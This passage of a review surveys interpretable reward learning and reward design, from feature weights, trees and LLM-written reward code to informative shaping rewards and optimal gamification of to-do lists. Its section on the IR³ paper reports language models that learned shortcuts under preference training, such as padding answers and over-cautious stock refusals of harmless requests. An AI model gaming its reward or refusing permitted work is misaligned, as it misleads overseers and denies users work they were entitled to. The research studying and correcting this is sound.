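A person chooses and names the features f, and the algorithm finds the weights w. In the corridor, suppose the features are "enters cell 5", with weight E, and "makes a move", with weight M. Leaving from cell 4 then gives a total reward of E + M and wandering forever gives 10M, so walking right is best whenever E is greater than 9M. The features reduce the unknown numbers from eight to two, and anyone can state each reward that meets this condition in a sentence. Two examples are the goal reward (E = 1, M = 0) and a penalty of 1 for every move (E = 0, M = −1).

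The advantage reward can't be written with these two features, because neither distinguishes left from right. If we add a third feature, "steps left", the reward "lose a point for each step left" also explains the expert's behaviour, and a learner can follow it without planning. So whoever chooses the features partly decides, before the algorithm sees any data, whether a learner can use the reward as step-by-step advice.

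This form suits medicine because doctors already talk about treatment as a balance of named goals. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer the rewards that intensive-care clinicians have in mind when they take patients off ventilators and adjust sedatives. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, describes clinical rewards of this kind as weights over goals such as physiological stability, oxygenation and time on the ventilator. It also notes the underlying assumption that clinicians' behaviour encodes a coherent reward.

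Three weights leave out a lot that a trainee would want to know, even if they look like a statement of priorities. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, argue that a reward alone can't show how aggressive or flexible a clinician is. In their view, most IRL treats the reward as a "mathematical intermediary" for copying behaviour. They also infer other things about the decision-maker, such as biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment. If a doctor keeps patients on ventilators too long because of a mistaken belief about the risks, a method that infers only a reward has to attribute this to a preference for ventilation.

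In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians recommendations instead of a reward. Clinicians often find treatment strategies from reinforcement learning hard to interpret, so the researchers looked for a small number of situations in which clinicians make very different treatment choices, and inferred what to do in each.

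### Learning which features matter

A weighted sum of speed and distance can't express a rule such as "drive fast, except near a police car". In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun replaced the sum with a Gaussian process in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. This method proved too slow for Rucker and colleagues' target game.

Like KPIRL, it relies on a Gaussian kernel to measure how similar two states i and j are:

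k(i, j) = β · exp( −½ · sum over features of Λ · (difference in that feature)² )

Each feature has its own Λ. If Λ is near zero, two states can differ in that feature and still count as similar, so the feature hardly affects the reward. The algorithm adjusts the Λs and the rewards of a set of reference states together to make the expert's moves probable and the reward function simple. A sparsity penalty pushes the Λs of irrelevant features towards zero.

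In one test, Levine and colleagues used 32 × 32 grids containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive near both an object of colour 1 and an object of colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, their method inferred rewards that produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, and adding irrelevant colours did little harm. The method also outperformed competing methods on a driving task with human demonstrations. Levine and colleagues chose these tests to be hard for weighted sums, and they expect older methods to do about as well when somebody already knows the right features.

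The list of Λs is short and readable, but it shows only which features matter. A driver who sees a large Λ on "distance to the nearest police car" can't tell whether to be near the police or far away, or how far. The reward itself is a weighted combination of similarities to all the reference states, which nobody could calculate while driving. Levine and colleagues showed their rewards as coloured maps, and the people in their experiments supplied demonstrations but did not learn from the results.

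### Decision trees with a reward at each leaf

A decision tree can represent the police rule directly. The reader starts at the top, answers a yes-or-no question such as "is the speed at least 2?", follows the matching branch to the next question, and stops at a leaf, which holds the reward. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fit such trees to people's comparisons between pieces of behaviour. This isn't IRL in the strict sense, because nobody demonstrates the task, but the restriction on the form would be the same. They build a tree as follows:

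1. Show people pairs of recorded attempts and ask which is better.
2. Calculate a score for each attempt that fits all the comparisons as well as possible.
3. Divide each attempt's score equally among its time steps.
4. Put all the steps in one group, then split it with the question that makes the scores within each new group most alike. Keep splitting until the tree reaches a maximum size.
5. Undo the splits one at a time, and keep the version with the lowest total of prediction error plus α times the number of leaves.

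The reward at each leaf is the average score of the steps that reach it. Step 5 regularises the reward, measuring complexity by the number of leaves.

In the corridor, the goal reward needs a tree with two leaves (1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere), and the advantage reward needs five. A reward of −1 for stepping left and 0 otherwise also has two leaves and also explains the expert. The penalty is therefore the same for both two-leaf trees, although only the first states the aim, while the second is an instruction not to step left.

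Step 3 can obscure which moves made an attempt good. Suppose one walker goes straight from cell 1 to the exit and scores 1, while another bumps into the wall four times and scores −1. Each of the first walker's moves gets 0.25, so entering cell 2 earns as much as reaching the exit. The fitted tree splits only on whether the learner is past cell 1, so a learner who follows it earns more by wandering around cells 2 to 4 than by leaving.

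Bewley and Lecue ran into this problem with human comparisons. They collected judgements from 62 people on four simulated tasks, with about 600 comparisons per task, or roughly an hour of human time. Agents trained on the resulting trees landed a lunar module and balanced a pendulum almost as well as agents trained on comparisons generated from the true reward. The agents trained on human comparisons failed on the other two tasks, navigating a maze and driving a small car to a goal.

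The car's tree showed why, and a reader could see the problem there without watching the car drive. The tree correctly gave the highest reward for being close to the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow horizontal strip and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead, and the method treated that pattern as part of the task.

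A tree can also be accurate in detail. In the maze, one leaf of a tree learned from program-generated comparisons covered positions with x ≥ 7.95 and y ≥ 8.06, while the food was at x ≥ 8 and y ≥ 8. The trees learned from human comparisons all rewarded being in certain states and never used the action taken, so a learner has to work out how to reach those states.

### Trees trained like neural networks

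Questions about single measurements don't work for images, because a single pixel means little. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023), each node instead calculates a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of going left. The tree's reward is the average of the leaves' rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. This average changes smoothly with the nodes' weights, so the tree can learn by gradient descent, as a neural network does.

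Averaging the leaves also makes the tree harder to read, because every leaf contributes to every reward. Kalra and Brown therefore tried a second version that uses only the most probable leaf. In a grid of handwritten digits where higher digits were worth more, the averaged version reached 97 per cent of the best possible score and the single-leaf version reached 93 per cent. That tree had four levels of questions, and they admit that it was hard to interpret.

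They had their clearest success reading a much smaller tree, for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The true reward required the pole to stay upright and the cart to stay on a central stretch of track. The training data came from random movements, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart went out of bounds. Three questions were enough to show that the tree had learned about the pole's angle and almost nothing about the cart's position.

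| Reward used in training | Steps in bounds, normal start (maximum 200) | Steps in bounds, start at the edge of the track |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200 | 172 |
| Tree, single leaf | 200 | 8 |
| Tree, average of leaves | 191 | 9 |
| Neural network | 156 | 21 |

The single-leaf tree worked as well as the true reward in ordinary tests but was nearly useless at the edge. The neural network had the same fault, though Kalra and Brown could discover it only by training and testing an agent.

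The trees were less successful on two Atari games. The best tree scored 29 on Breakout, against 49 for a neural network, and 95 on Beam Rider, against 255. These scores are averages of the middle half of results, which limits the effect of extreme runs. Single-leaf rewards seemed to hurt performance in these harder tasks, perhaps because they were too sparse. Kalra and Brown describe a tension between rewards that guide a learner well and rewards simple enough to read.

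### GRACE: evolving reward code with a language model

Program code is more flexible than a decision tree. A short program can measure distances, compare words with what is on a screen, and name its parts. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python that explain an expert's behaviour. Unlike earlier systems of this kind, it needs neither a description of the task nor access to the true reward.

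Code has no gradient to follow, so GRACE improves it by evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, changes some of them and retains the best:

1. The language model reads some expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions. It can also pick out the states in which the expert has completed the task.
2. GRACE tests each function on expert states and on negative states, which initially come from random behaviour. A good function gives high rewards to the first and low rewards to the second.
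3. It picks functions to improve, favouring the better ones. The language model receives the code, some states that the function scored badly, and the rewards it gave them. It then writes a corrected version.
4. The best functions survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 100 generations in the standard settings.
5. In some tasks, GRACE trains an agent on the best reward, adds the states the agent visits to the negative examples, and starts another round of improvement.

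The score in step 2 comes from AIRL:

fitness(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

Here D(s) is the discriminator's output, calculated from the code's reward r. Sapora and colleagues say that writing the reward as code regularises it implicitly, but GRACE has no explicit penalty on code length, so a long and tangled program can still have the highest fitness.

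Step 5 exposes mistakes in the reward, because an agent that exploits a mistake produces examples of it. It may also cause trouble late in training, when an agent that has learned the task visits the same good states as the expert and GRACE labels those states as negative. GAIL's discriminator has a similar problem. On the physical-control tasks, GRACE limits this problem by revising the reward only when its fitness on the new data is low.

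### How well agents learned from the code

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". They used 20 levels, including three new ones that could not have been in any language model's training data. GRACE received eight expert trajectories per level and the imitation method GAIL received 2,000. They trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and included a third set of agents that learned from the true reward, which is given only for success.

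| BabyAI level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door given by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Open the door matching the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
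| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE's success rate equalled or beat GAIL's on all 20 levels. The comparison somewhat favours GRACE, because its code read an exact list of objects and colours while GAIL's reward model worked from pictures. GRACE sometimes beat the true reward too, probably because its code also rewarded partial progress.

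Its rewards separated goal states from other states perfectly on every level, including on trajectories held back for testing. But on the matching-door level, agents trained on such a reward succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. A reward that classifies recorded behaviour without error can therefore still train agents poorly. It may give them too little guidance before they reach the goal, or it may be wrong about situations missing from the recordings.

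When a reward fits the data but agents fail to learn from it, GRACE prompts the language model with whole expert trajectories to write a reward that rises steadily along them. This worked on the level with two doors, where agents got stuck using the first version of the reward.

The second benchmark was physical control of four simulated bodies.

| Body | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
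|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE scored higher than both older methods on the hopper and the ant. The walker's scores varied too much between runs to rank the methods. On the humanoid, both older methods scored higher than GRACE. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

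The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on Android phones, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight of each of two stopwatch tasks. GRACE again perfectly separated the expert's recordings from others, and agents learned the tasks from its rewards.

### Reading the code

Of the rewards in these papers, the one for setting a timer is the most promising for teaching a person. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and 100 once all the digits are correct. To set a timer for six hours, a user opens the tab and types 60000. The first four key presses raise the reward to 0.34, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.76, and the fifth raises it to 100. Someone who had never used the app could follow this without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

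A reader can also check the code for errors. A comment shows that it gives full marks whether or not the timer is running. One rule appears to have a bug. It searches the screen for a number of minutes followed by a number of seconds and assumes zero hours, so it would read "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds" as five minutes.

One of the BabyAI rewards is nearly as clear. It gives 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target in steps. This bonus doesn't have the form that the shaping theorem requires, so it could in principle lead an agent to stay near the target without finishing. But in a 100-step episode, staying next to the target earns at most 50, less than the 100 for finishing.

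The hopper's reward is also code, but it is much harder to learn from. It uses nine inputs and identifies them only by number, as in "state[0]". Some of its comments are wrong. One describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of inputs 0 and 1, but the line below it adds twice the value, which is a penalty when the value is negative. That line and two later ones together lower the reward by 2.5 points for a value of −1 and by 2 points for a value of +1. The reward is highest when these inputs are zero, but someone who trusted the comment would make them as negative as possible.

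Comments don't change what the code computes, so these mistakes didn't affect the agents' scores. But human readers rely on comments and names, and GRACE's fitness measure doesn't check either. The language model also got some tasks wrong. Its reward for sorting objects by colour sometimes checked that both objects had been picked up and dropped, but not where they landed. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may make fewer such errors.

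### Reading the goals of fraudsters and language models

Two other papers from 2026 use interpretable IRL to understand someone else's aims rather than to teach. The first, by He and colleagues, studies payment fraud. Many of its features combine the last outcome with the next action, so switching cards after a refusal can have a different weight from switching cards in general.

One method finds suspicious stretches in a real payment history by comparing the reward of each payment with the average reward of 64 alternatives the user might have chosen. In one case, the high-scoring stretch contained rapid attempts to pay a fixed amount with several cards, then further attempts at a lower fixed amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95 per cent of histories that ended in fraud and 0.25 per cent of those that ended in a legitimate payment.

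The payments company Ant International uses the system, and its analysts see cues from the reward on their screens. In a 30-day test, training two fraud detectors on artificial fraud generated by the method helped them catch about three percentage points more of the fraud among the riskiest 2 per cent of payments. The test didn't measure whether the cues helped analysts work better.

The second paper applies IRL to language models. Developers often train a model to score highly on a reward learned from human preferences, and the model may find shortcuts, such as writing longer answers. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer what a model learned to pursue by comparing its answers with those of the same model before this training. Their reward network learns to pick out the trained model's answer from a group in which the other answers come from the earlier model. In theory, the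 reward of an answer is

R = log( probability under the trained model / probability under the earlier model ) + a constant for the question

This reward is related to the log-policy reward, so it restates what the model does. To make it readable, Beigi and colleagues then use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the reward network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each of which adds to or subtracts from the reward. GPT-4o labels a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes such after-the-fact explanations from models that are understandable by design, like trees and code.

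In tests with known rewards, the inferred reward ranked answers much as the true reward did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. The method found 22 suspicious features for a model that had learned to write long answers, with labels such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. It found 19 for an over-cautious model, including stock refusals and hedging. Penalising these features in further training cut the over-cautious model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent.

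Beigi and colleagues had to supply around 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour before the method could identify the responsible features. The labels are summaries written by a language model, and the main experiments didn't test whether people could predict anything from them. The improvement came from an algorithm that used the features directly, so it would have happened even if every label had been wrong.

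### From readable to usable

A form that is suitable for checking a reward function may not be suitable for learning from it. A person checking the function can spend an afternoon on it with a calculator and the documentation, while a learner has to work out how it applies to the current situation, usually within seconds.

| Reward | Can a person work it out unaided? | Can a learner see its inputs while acting? |
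|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process for driving | No, it involves every reference state | Roughly, as distances and speeds |
| Small tree with thresholds | Yes | Depends on the measurement; angles and speeds may need a gauge |
| Tree for images | No, each question weighs every pixel | Yes, but not the weights |
| Code for the phone timer | Yes | Yes |
| Code for the hopper | With a calculator | Only with a key to the numbered inputs |
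| Weighted features of payments | With a calculator | Yes, in the payment history |
| Features of a language model's reward | No, it takes two neural networks | The text, but not the features |

The two small trees for the corridor show why the second column matters. "Is this cell 5?" and "Did you step left?" are equally short. In the dark, a learner can't see which cell it is in but always knows which way it stepped, so only the second question helps it choose a move.

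None of these papers' main experiments tested whether people act better when they have the reward. People drove simulated cars for Levine and colleagues, compared recordings for Bewley and Lecue, and unknowingly supplied phone recordings for GRACE. He and colleagues showed their reward to working analysts, but reported only how the detectors improved. In the other papers, the researchers displayed the reward and interpreted it themselves. Their readings of the car's tree and the cart's tree are good evidence that these forms help an expert find mistakes, but a beginner trying to steer has a different task.

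Players in Rucker and colleagues' target game acted on an inferred reward, but they saw only the points and never the rule, so the rule could be arbitrarily complicated. Showing points this way lets people use a reward without reading it, as long as a computer can track their every move. A learner without the computer needs a rule that is short enough to remember and whose inputs are visible at the time. Restricting the reward to small trees or short code can make it short enough, but someone still has to choose inputs that the learner can see. In these papers, the inputs usually came from whatever the simulator or database recorded.

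## Rewards that guide a learner who looks only a few steps ahead

The rule "1 point for entering cell 5" is short, and a learner with a map can see what it refers to. But it doesn't help a learner in cell 1 who thinks only about the next move, because both moves from there earn 0 points. A reward is informative if it distinguishes good moves from bad ones within the few steps a learner considers. People seldom consider many steps, because each extra step multiplies the number of possible futures.

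### Gaps at a short horizon

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measures informativeness by comparing moves over a limited number of steps. Suppose a learner in state s makes move a and then follows a good policy π. We add up only the first reward and the h rewards after it:

Q_h(s, a) = expected sum of γᵗ · rₜ, for t from 0 to h

The h-step gap is how much better the policy's own move looks than move a over this horizon:

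δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

With h = 0, the gap is just the difference in immediate reward. As h grows, it approaches the full long-run difference, which is the advantage of move a with its sign reversed. For the corridor's goal reward, the gaps between stepping right and stepping left are:

| Moves the learner counts | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
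| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.171 | 0.19 |
| 5 or more | 0.0729 | 0.1539 | 0.171 | 0.19 |

A gap of 0 means the learner has no reason to prefer either direction. A learner who counts one move has a gap of 0 everywhere except cell 4. Some gaps are larger at short horizons than in the long run, because a short-sighted learner overestimates the damage from a wrong move. In cell 3, a learner who counts two moves can reach the exit by going right but not by going left, and doesn't see that it could still turn round and get there later.

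With the advantage reward, the gaps equal those in the bottom row of the table, however many moves the learner counts. After the first move, the learner follows the best policy, whose moves all have an advantage of 0, so counting more moves doesn't change the gaps. Devidze proves the same for any task, showing that shaping a reward with its optimal value function makes the gap at every horizon equal to the long-run gap under the original reward.

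### ExpRD: informative rewards on a few states

The advantage reward is as informative as a reward can be by this measure, but it needs a number in almost every state. Devidze, Goran Radanovic, Parameswaran Kamalaruban and Adish Singla published a compromise in 2021, called ExpRD (for "explicable reward design"), which also appears in Devidze's thesis. It replaces a known reward with a new one that has to meet three conditions:

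- Any policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original. To enforce this, ExpRD requires the target move in each state to beat every wrong move in the long run, by at least the smallest margin that separated them before. This is a little weaker than the guarantee in the shaping theorem, which preserves every optimal policy. ExpRD may break a tie between two equally good policies.
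- The new reward should be as informative as possible. For each wrong move and each horizon h on a chosen list, ExpRD calculates how far the h-step gap falls short of the original long-run gap, and minimises the total shortfall. The advantage reward has a shortfall of 0.
- Only the goal states and at most B other states may have non-zero rewards.

If we know which states may carry a reward, finding the reward values is a standard optimisation problem, because each h-step gap is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Choosing the states is harder. ExpRD repeatedly adds the state that reduces the shortfall most, until it has chosen B states. A designer can also favour particular states, such as doorways. Devidze proves that, under some technical conditions, this greedy search achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible score.

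In the corridor, the budget needed for full guidance depends on the learner. If the learner looks one move ahead and the budget allows a reward in one extra cell, that reward goes in cell 3, where the goal reward leaves the largest shortfall (0.171). A penalty of 0.171 for stepping left there is enough to remove the shortfall, but cells 1 and 2 remain without guidance. This learner needs a reward in all four cells to be fully guided.

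A learner who counts two moves needs extra rewards only in cell 1, where every move, in either direction, gets a penalty of 0.171. Stepping left from cell 2 then leads to a penalty one move later, and stepping left in cell 1 leads to two penalties. From cells 3 and 4, the exit is already within two moves. A learner who counts four moves needs no extra rewards.

Devidze tested ExpRD on a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms, with a goal in the far corner and a one-in-ten chance that a different move would replace the chosen one. The learner was a Q-learning program that trained on the new rewards, but Devidze measured its performance by the original reward. A handmade reward, which gave 1 for the best move and −1 for the others in five selected cells, led the program to the wrong behaviour. ExpRD's reward used the same five cells and did not have this fault. The program learned about as well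 when ExpRD chose the cells itself and used only three.

In a second task, the program had to collect a key at one end of a line before going to the goal at the other. It failed to learn from the original reward, which came only when the task was finished. Using a simplified version of the task with 40 states and a budget of five, ExpRD gave a large reward for picking up the key, much as a human teacher might.

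### Rewards that change with the learner

A good hint for a beginner may be useless a week later. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore redesign the reward repeatedly during training. In the form that they use in practice, which considers only immediate rewards, their criterion is the average, over the states and moves in the learner's current behaviour, of

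μ(s) · π(a|s) · [ A(s, a) − average A in s ] · [ R(s, a) − average R in s ]

Here μ(s) is how often the target policy visits state s, π is the learner's current policy, A is the advantage under the target policy and the original reward, and R is the new reward. Both averages are over the moves the learner currently makes. A reward scores well if it gives higher values to better moves in states that both the learner and the target policy reach.

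This simplifies when each state has only two moves, as in the corridor. If the learner steps right with probability p, each cell contributes the advantage gap times the reward gap, multiplied by 2p²(1 − p)² and by how often each party visits the cell. The factor 2p²(1 − p)² is 0.125 for a learner who steps right half the time and 0.016 for one who steps right nine times in ten. By this measure, extra reward therefore helps most in cells where the learner is still unsure which way to step.

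But the multiplier is also 0.016 for someone who steps left nine times in ten, and it is 0 for someone who always steps left. This makes sense for the programs the criterion comes from, because they learn by adjusting the probabilities of moves they try and can't learn much about a move they never make. A human teacher, though, would probably correct a firm bad habit first.

Devidze and colleagues tested the method on similar room and key tasks. They also restricted the reward to one number per action in each of ten regions of the room map, and to a small tree for the key task. Programs learned faster from the adaptive rewards than from the original reward, ExpRD's reward, or one that met the invariance condition without maximising informativeness. The benefit was greater for a group of five learners that started with different faulty behaviours, such as often going the wrong way at doorways.

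This method would be difficult to use with people. The teacher has to know the learner's probability of making each move in each state, which is easy to read from a program but not from a person. The published figures show the rewards still changing after 100,000 practice episodes, and Devidze and colleagues warn that changing rewards could make even a program's learning unstable. The method also doesn't produce a standalone reward that the learner can keep at the end.

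Both methods start from a known reward and an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it, so neither has to infer what an expert wants. The tests used only programs as learners, although Devidze mentions educational games and training simulators for people as reasons to want such rewards.

### Optimal gamification

Gamification means adding points, levels and badges to activities that aren't games. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (2016), Lieder and Griffiths argued that designers had no principled way to decide how many points an action should earn. They proposed using the shaping theorem to set the points.

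Their starting point was that people give too much weight to immediate outcomes, partly because long-term planning is so hard. So they looked for pseudo-rewards, points added to a task's own reward, that would make the best action the one with the highest immediate total. They set the potential Φ to the optimal value function, so the total for an action is

r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

This is the advantage reward from the corridor, used here to help people choose. Someone who simply picks the action with the highest immediate reward takes the best long-term action, and so does someone who plans ahead.

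### Six cities and a costly flight

Lieder and Griffiths tested the idea with a game in which players flew a plane between six cities. Each city offered two flights, each with a known profit or loss, and the round had a one-in-six chance of ending after every flight. The best plan was a loop through Smithsville, Jonesville, Williamsville and Bakersville. Its first flight earns 140 and the next three lose 30, 70 and 30, leaving a profit of 10. The difficult choice is at Williamsville, where the best plan takes a flight that loses 70 even though the other loses only 30.

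With the optimal pseudo-rewards added, the correct flight in every city showed a gain of 2. At Williamsville, the other flight showed a loss of 12. Lieder and Griffiths also shifted all the pseudo-rewards by a constant so that they averaged zero. Such a shift can change the best policy in the corridor, where the learner decides when to leave, but not in this task, where only chance determined when a round ended.

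Each player saw one of four versions of the map, but the researchers scored every player by the original profits and losses. After exclusions, 186 players remained.

| Points added to the flights | Planning needed to find the best route | Median score per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 flights ahead | −18.75 |
| Optimal pseudo-rewards | 1 flight ahead | +5.00 |
| Pseudo-rewards based on distance to Smithsville | 2 to 3 flights ahead | −5.00 |
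| Bonus of 50 for each flight that brings Smithsville closer | Best route no longer looks best | −21.25 |

The optimal and distance-based points both improved scores significantly, and the optimal ones worked better. Players with the optimal points also decided faster, taking a median of 1.14 seconds instead of 1.72. The first three rows suggest that informativeness matters to people as well as to programs, since the median score rose as the amount of planning fell. However, these results come from one game, and the three maps also differed in other ways, such as the size of the losses they showed.

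The bonus of 50 failed because it violated the conditions of the shaping theorem. Players received it for approaching Smithsville but lost nothing for moving away, so they could collect it again on every lap. A shorter loop through Jonesville and Clarksville makes no profit under the original fares, but it earns two bonuses in three flights, while the best loop earns two in four. With bonuses included, the short loop earns about 33 points a flight and the best loop 27.5. Players were drawn to the short loop and got worse with practice, choosing the right flight from Jonesville less often in their last five rounds than in their first five.

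### Stars that players had to add up

In the first experiment, players didn't know that anyone had altered the profits and losses. Most designers can't change the real reward for an action, but they can show points next to it. The second experiment therefore compared three ways of presenting the optimal pseudo-rewards. It used the same flights, with all amounts divided by ten and given in dollars. The final analysis included 316 players.

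| Presentation | Median result per round |
|---|---|
| No pseudo-rewards | −$0.73 |
| Built into the profits and losses | +$0.42 |
| Stars showing the profit or loss plus the pseudo-reward | +$0.17 |
| Stars showing the pseudo-reward alone | −$0.50 |

Stars had no cash value, but they earned promotions for the player's character. Stars that showed the combined total worked about as well as changing the payoffs. Stars that showed only the pseudo-reward were not significantly better than no stars (p = .83).

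Players who saw the stars separately had to add them to the dollars. The best flight from Smithsville showed a profit of $14 and a penalty of 13.1 stars, and the best flight from Williamsville showed a loss of $7 and a gain of 7.9 stars. Each pair adds up to 0.9. The instructions explained that the flight with the highest sum was best, so these players had all the information they needed. But anyone who followed only the money still faced the original planning problem, and the stars made sense only when added to the money.

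In most real tasks, the payoff comes from an employer, an examiner or the player's own body, so it is natural to show points separately from the payoff. These results suggest that people should see the combined total instead. How people interpret a number of points can't be worked out from a formula for the best action.

### Points on a to-do list

Lieder's group next tried the method on a to-do list of five essay-writing tasks. Participants earned a $20 bonus if they finished all five within ten days. Before starting, each of the 111 participants received a list with no points, the same number of points for every task, optimal points, or the optimal points labelled as dollars. The optimal points reflected how much each task contributed to earning the bonus, so tasks that people found harder were worth more points.

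Among people given optimal points in either format, 85 per cent finished every task, compared with 56 per cent in the two control groups. Giving every task the same points had no benefit (54 per cent finished, compared with 59 per cent for a plain list). The dollar version of the optimal points did best, at 92 per cent, but people may have seen it as extra pay. When the optimal values were shown as ordinary points, 79 per cent finished. A simple comparison of that group with the two control groups gives p = .04, so the evidence that points themselves help is weaker than it appears from the combined 85 per cent.

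The points seem to have helped people start. The share who completed a first task rose from 60 to 87 per cent, and 95 per cent of all those who completed one, with or without optimal points, finished the rest. Planning was not the main obstacle, because everyone knew they had to do all five tasks to get $20.

In a fourth experiment, participants had to choose between two projects. Each had five tasks and required the same amount of work, but one was worth $20 and the other $1. The optimal method gave negative points to tasks in the $1 project because people could earn more by spending the time on other work. A simpler scheme gave points in proportion to a task's length, regardless of project.

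| Points shown | Worked on the $1 project | Finished the $20 project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 35% |
| In proportion to length | 42% | 37% |
| Optimal | 11% | 42% |

The groups differed significantly in how many people worked on the $1 project but not in how many finished the $20 one. Points in proportion to length, an obvious choice for a designer, appear not to have helped.

None of the four experiments included a group that was simply told what to do. An arrow next to the best flight might have worked as well as a gain of 2, and so might a note advising people to ignore the $1 project. Lieder's group argues that instructions would undermine people's motivation and sense of autonomy, while points leave them free to choose. In the last experiment, the 49 people who rated the website reported no significant differences in autonomy or manipulation between the three lists. But since no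 group received instructions, we can't tell whether points feel freer than advice.

### Brain points for learning a skill

The flight game and the to-do lists reward people for doing a task. Xu, Wirzberger and Lieder (2019), in *How should we incentivize learning?*, applied the same formula to the decision to learn something new. They were responding to an educational game that gave children "brain points" for effort and persistence. The children persisted longer, but some found easy ways to collect the points without learning anything.

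Xu and colleagues model learning as trial and error. If a skill has k possible methods and only one works, the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/k, the next with probability 1/(k − 1), and so on. Each failure therefore brings the learner closer to success. The points for an action are

γ · expected V\*(next state) − V\*(state) + r

where the state includes what the learner has already ruled out. Because the formula averages over what might happen next, a sensible attempt earns the same points whether it succeeds or fails.

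They tested this with a game in which 450 people steered a spaceship across a 6 × 6 board. Reaching the destination took ten steps with the arrow keys, but one of the 26 letter keys would teleport the ship straight there, and players had to find out which. Players lost 1 point for each key press and gained 20 for each arrival. The game had a 6 per cent chance of ending, apparently after each key press. (Xu and colleagues say after each round, but that doesn't fit the average scores they calculate.) Always using the arrows would earn 8 points on average, and trying letters until one worked would earn 154. By the formula, the first letter a player tries is worth about 10 brain points more than a first step with the arrows.

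| Measure | No brain points | Brain points |
|---|---|---|
| Tried a letter, among those who hadn't on the first move | 32% | 46% |
| Average number of letters tried | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Found the right letter | 15% | 24% |
| Average score | 24 | 48 |

The evidence that people tried more letters is fairly strong (p = .017 for the first row), but the evidence that they succeeded more often is weaker (p = .052 for finding the letter and, in a two-sided test, about .08 for the score). Only the group with brain points heard a pleasant sound when their points went up and an unpleasant one when they went down. No group was given simpler points, such as one for each new letter, so the experiment can't show that the formula was responsible for the improvement.

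Finding a letter is also a very small skill. Xu and colleagues call the experiment simplistic and say trials with real students should come before any practical advice. They also wanted to know whether people rewarded for learning in one setting would be keener to learn in another, but had not yet tested this.

### Longer lists

Real to-do lists are harder to score than experimental ones. To calculate the value function for n tasks, a program has to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of finished and unfinished tasks. Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2020), in *Optimal to-do list gamification*, reduce this number by planning first between goals and then between the tasks within each goal. For 20 tasks divided equally among five goals, it falls from 1,048,576 to 112.

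Users enter a value and a deadline for each goal and a time estimate for each task. The program multiplies the estimates by 1.39 because people usually underestimate how long tasks take. Stojcheski and colleagues evaluated the program mainly by how quickly and reliably it computed the points, and the online version still ran out of time on some large lists.

In the corridor, the formula gives the last step a pseudo-reward of −1, which cancels the reward for reaching the exit. On a to-do list, this could mean a penalty for finishing the last task of a project. Stojcheski and colleagues avoid this by treating finishing the last task and achieving the goal as separate events, so that the cancellation affects only the second.

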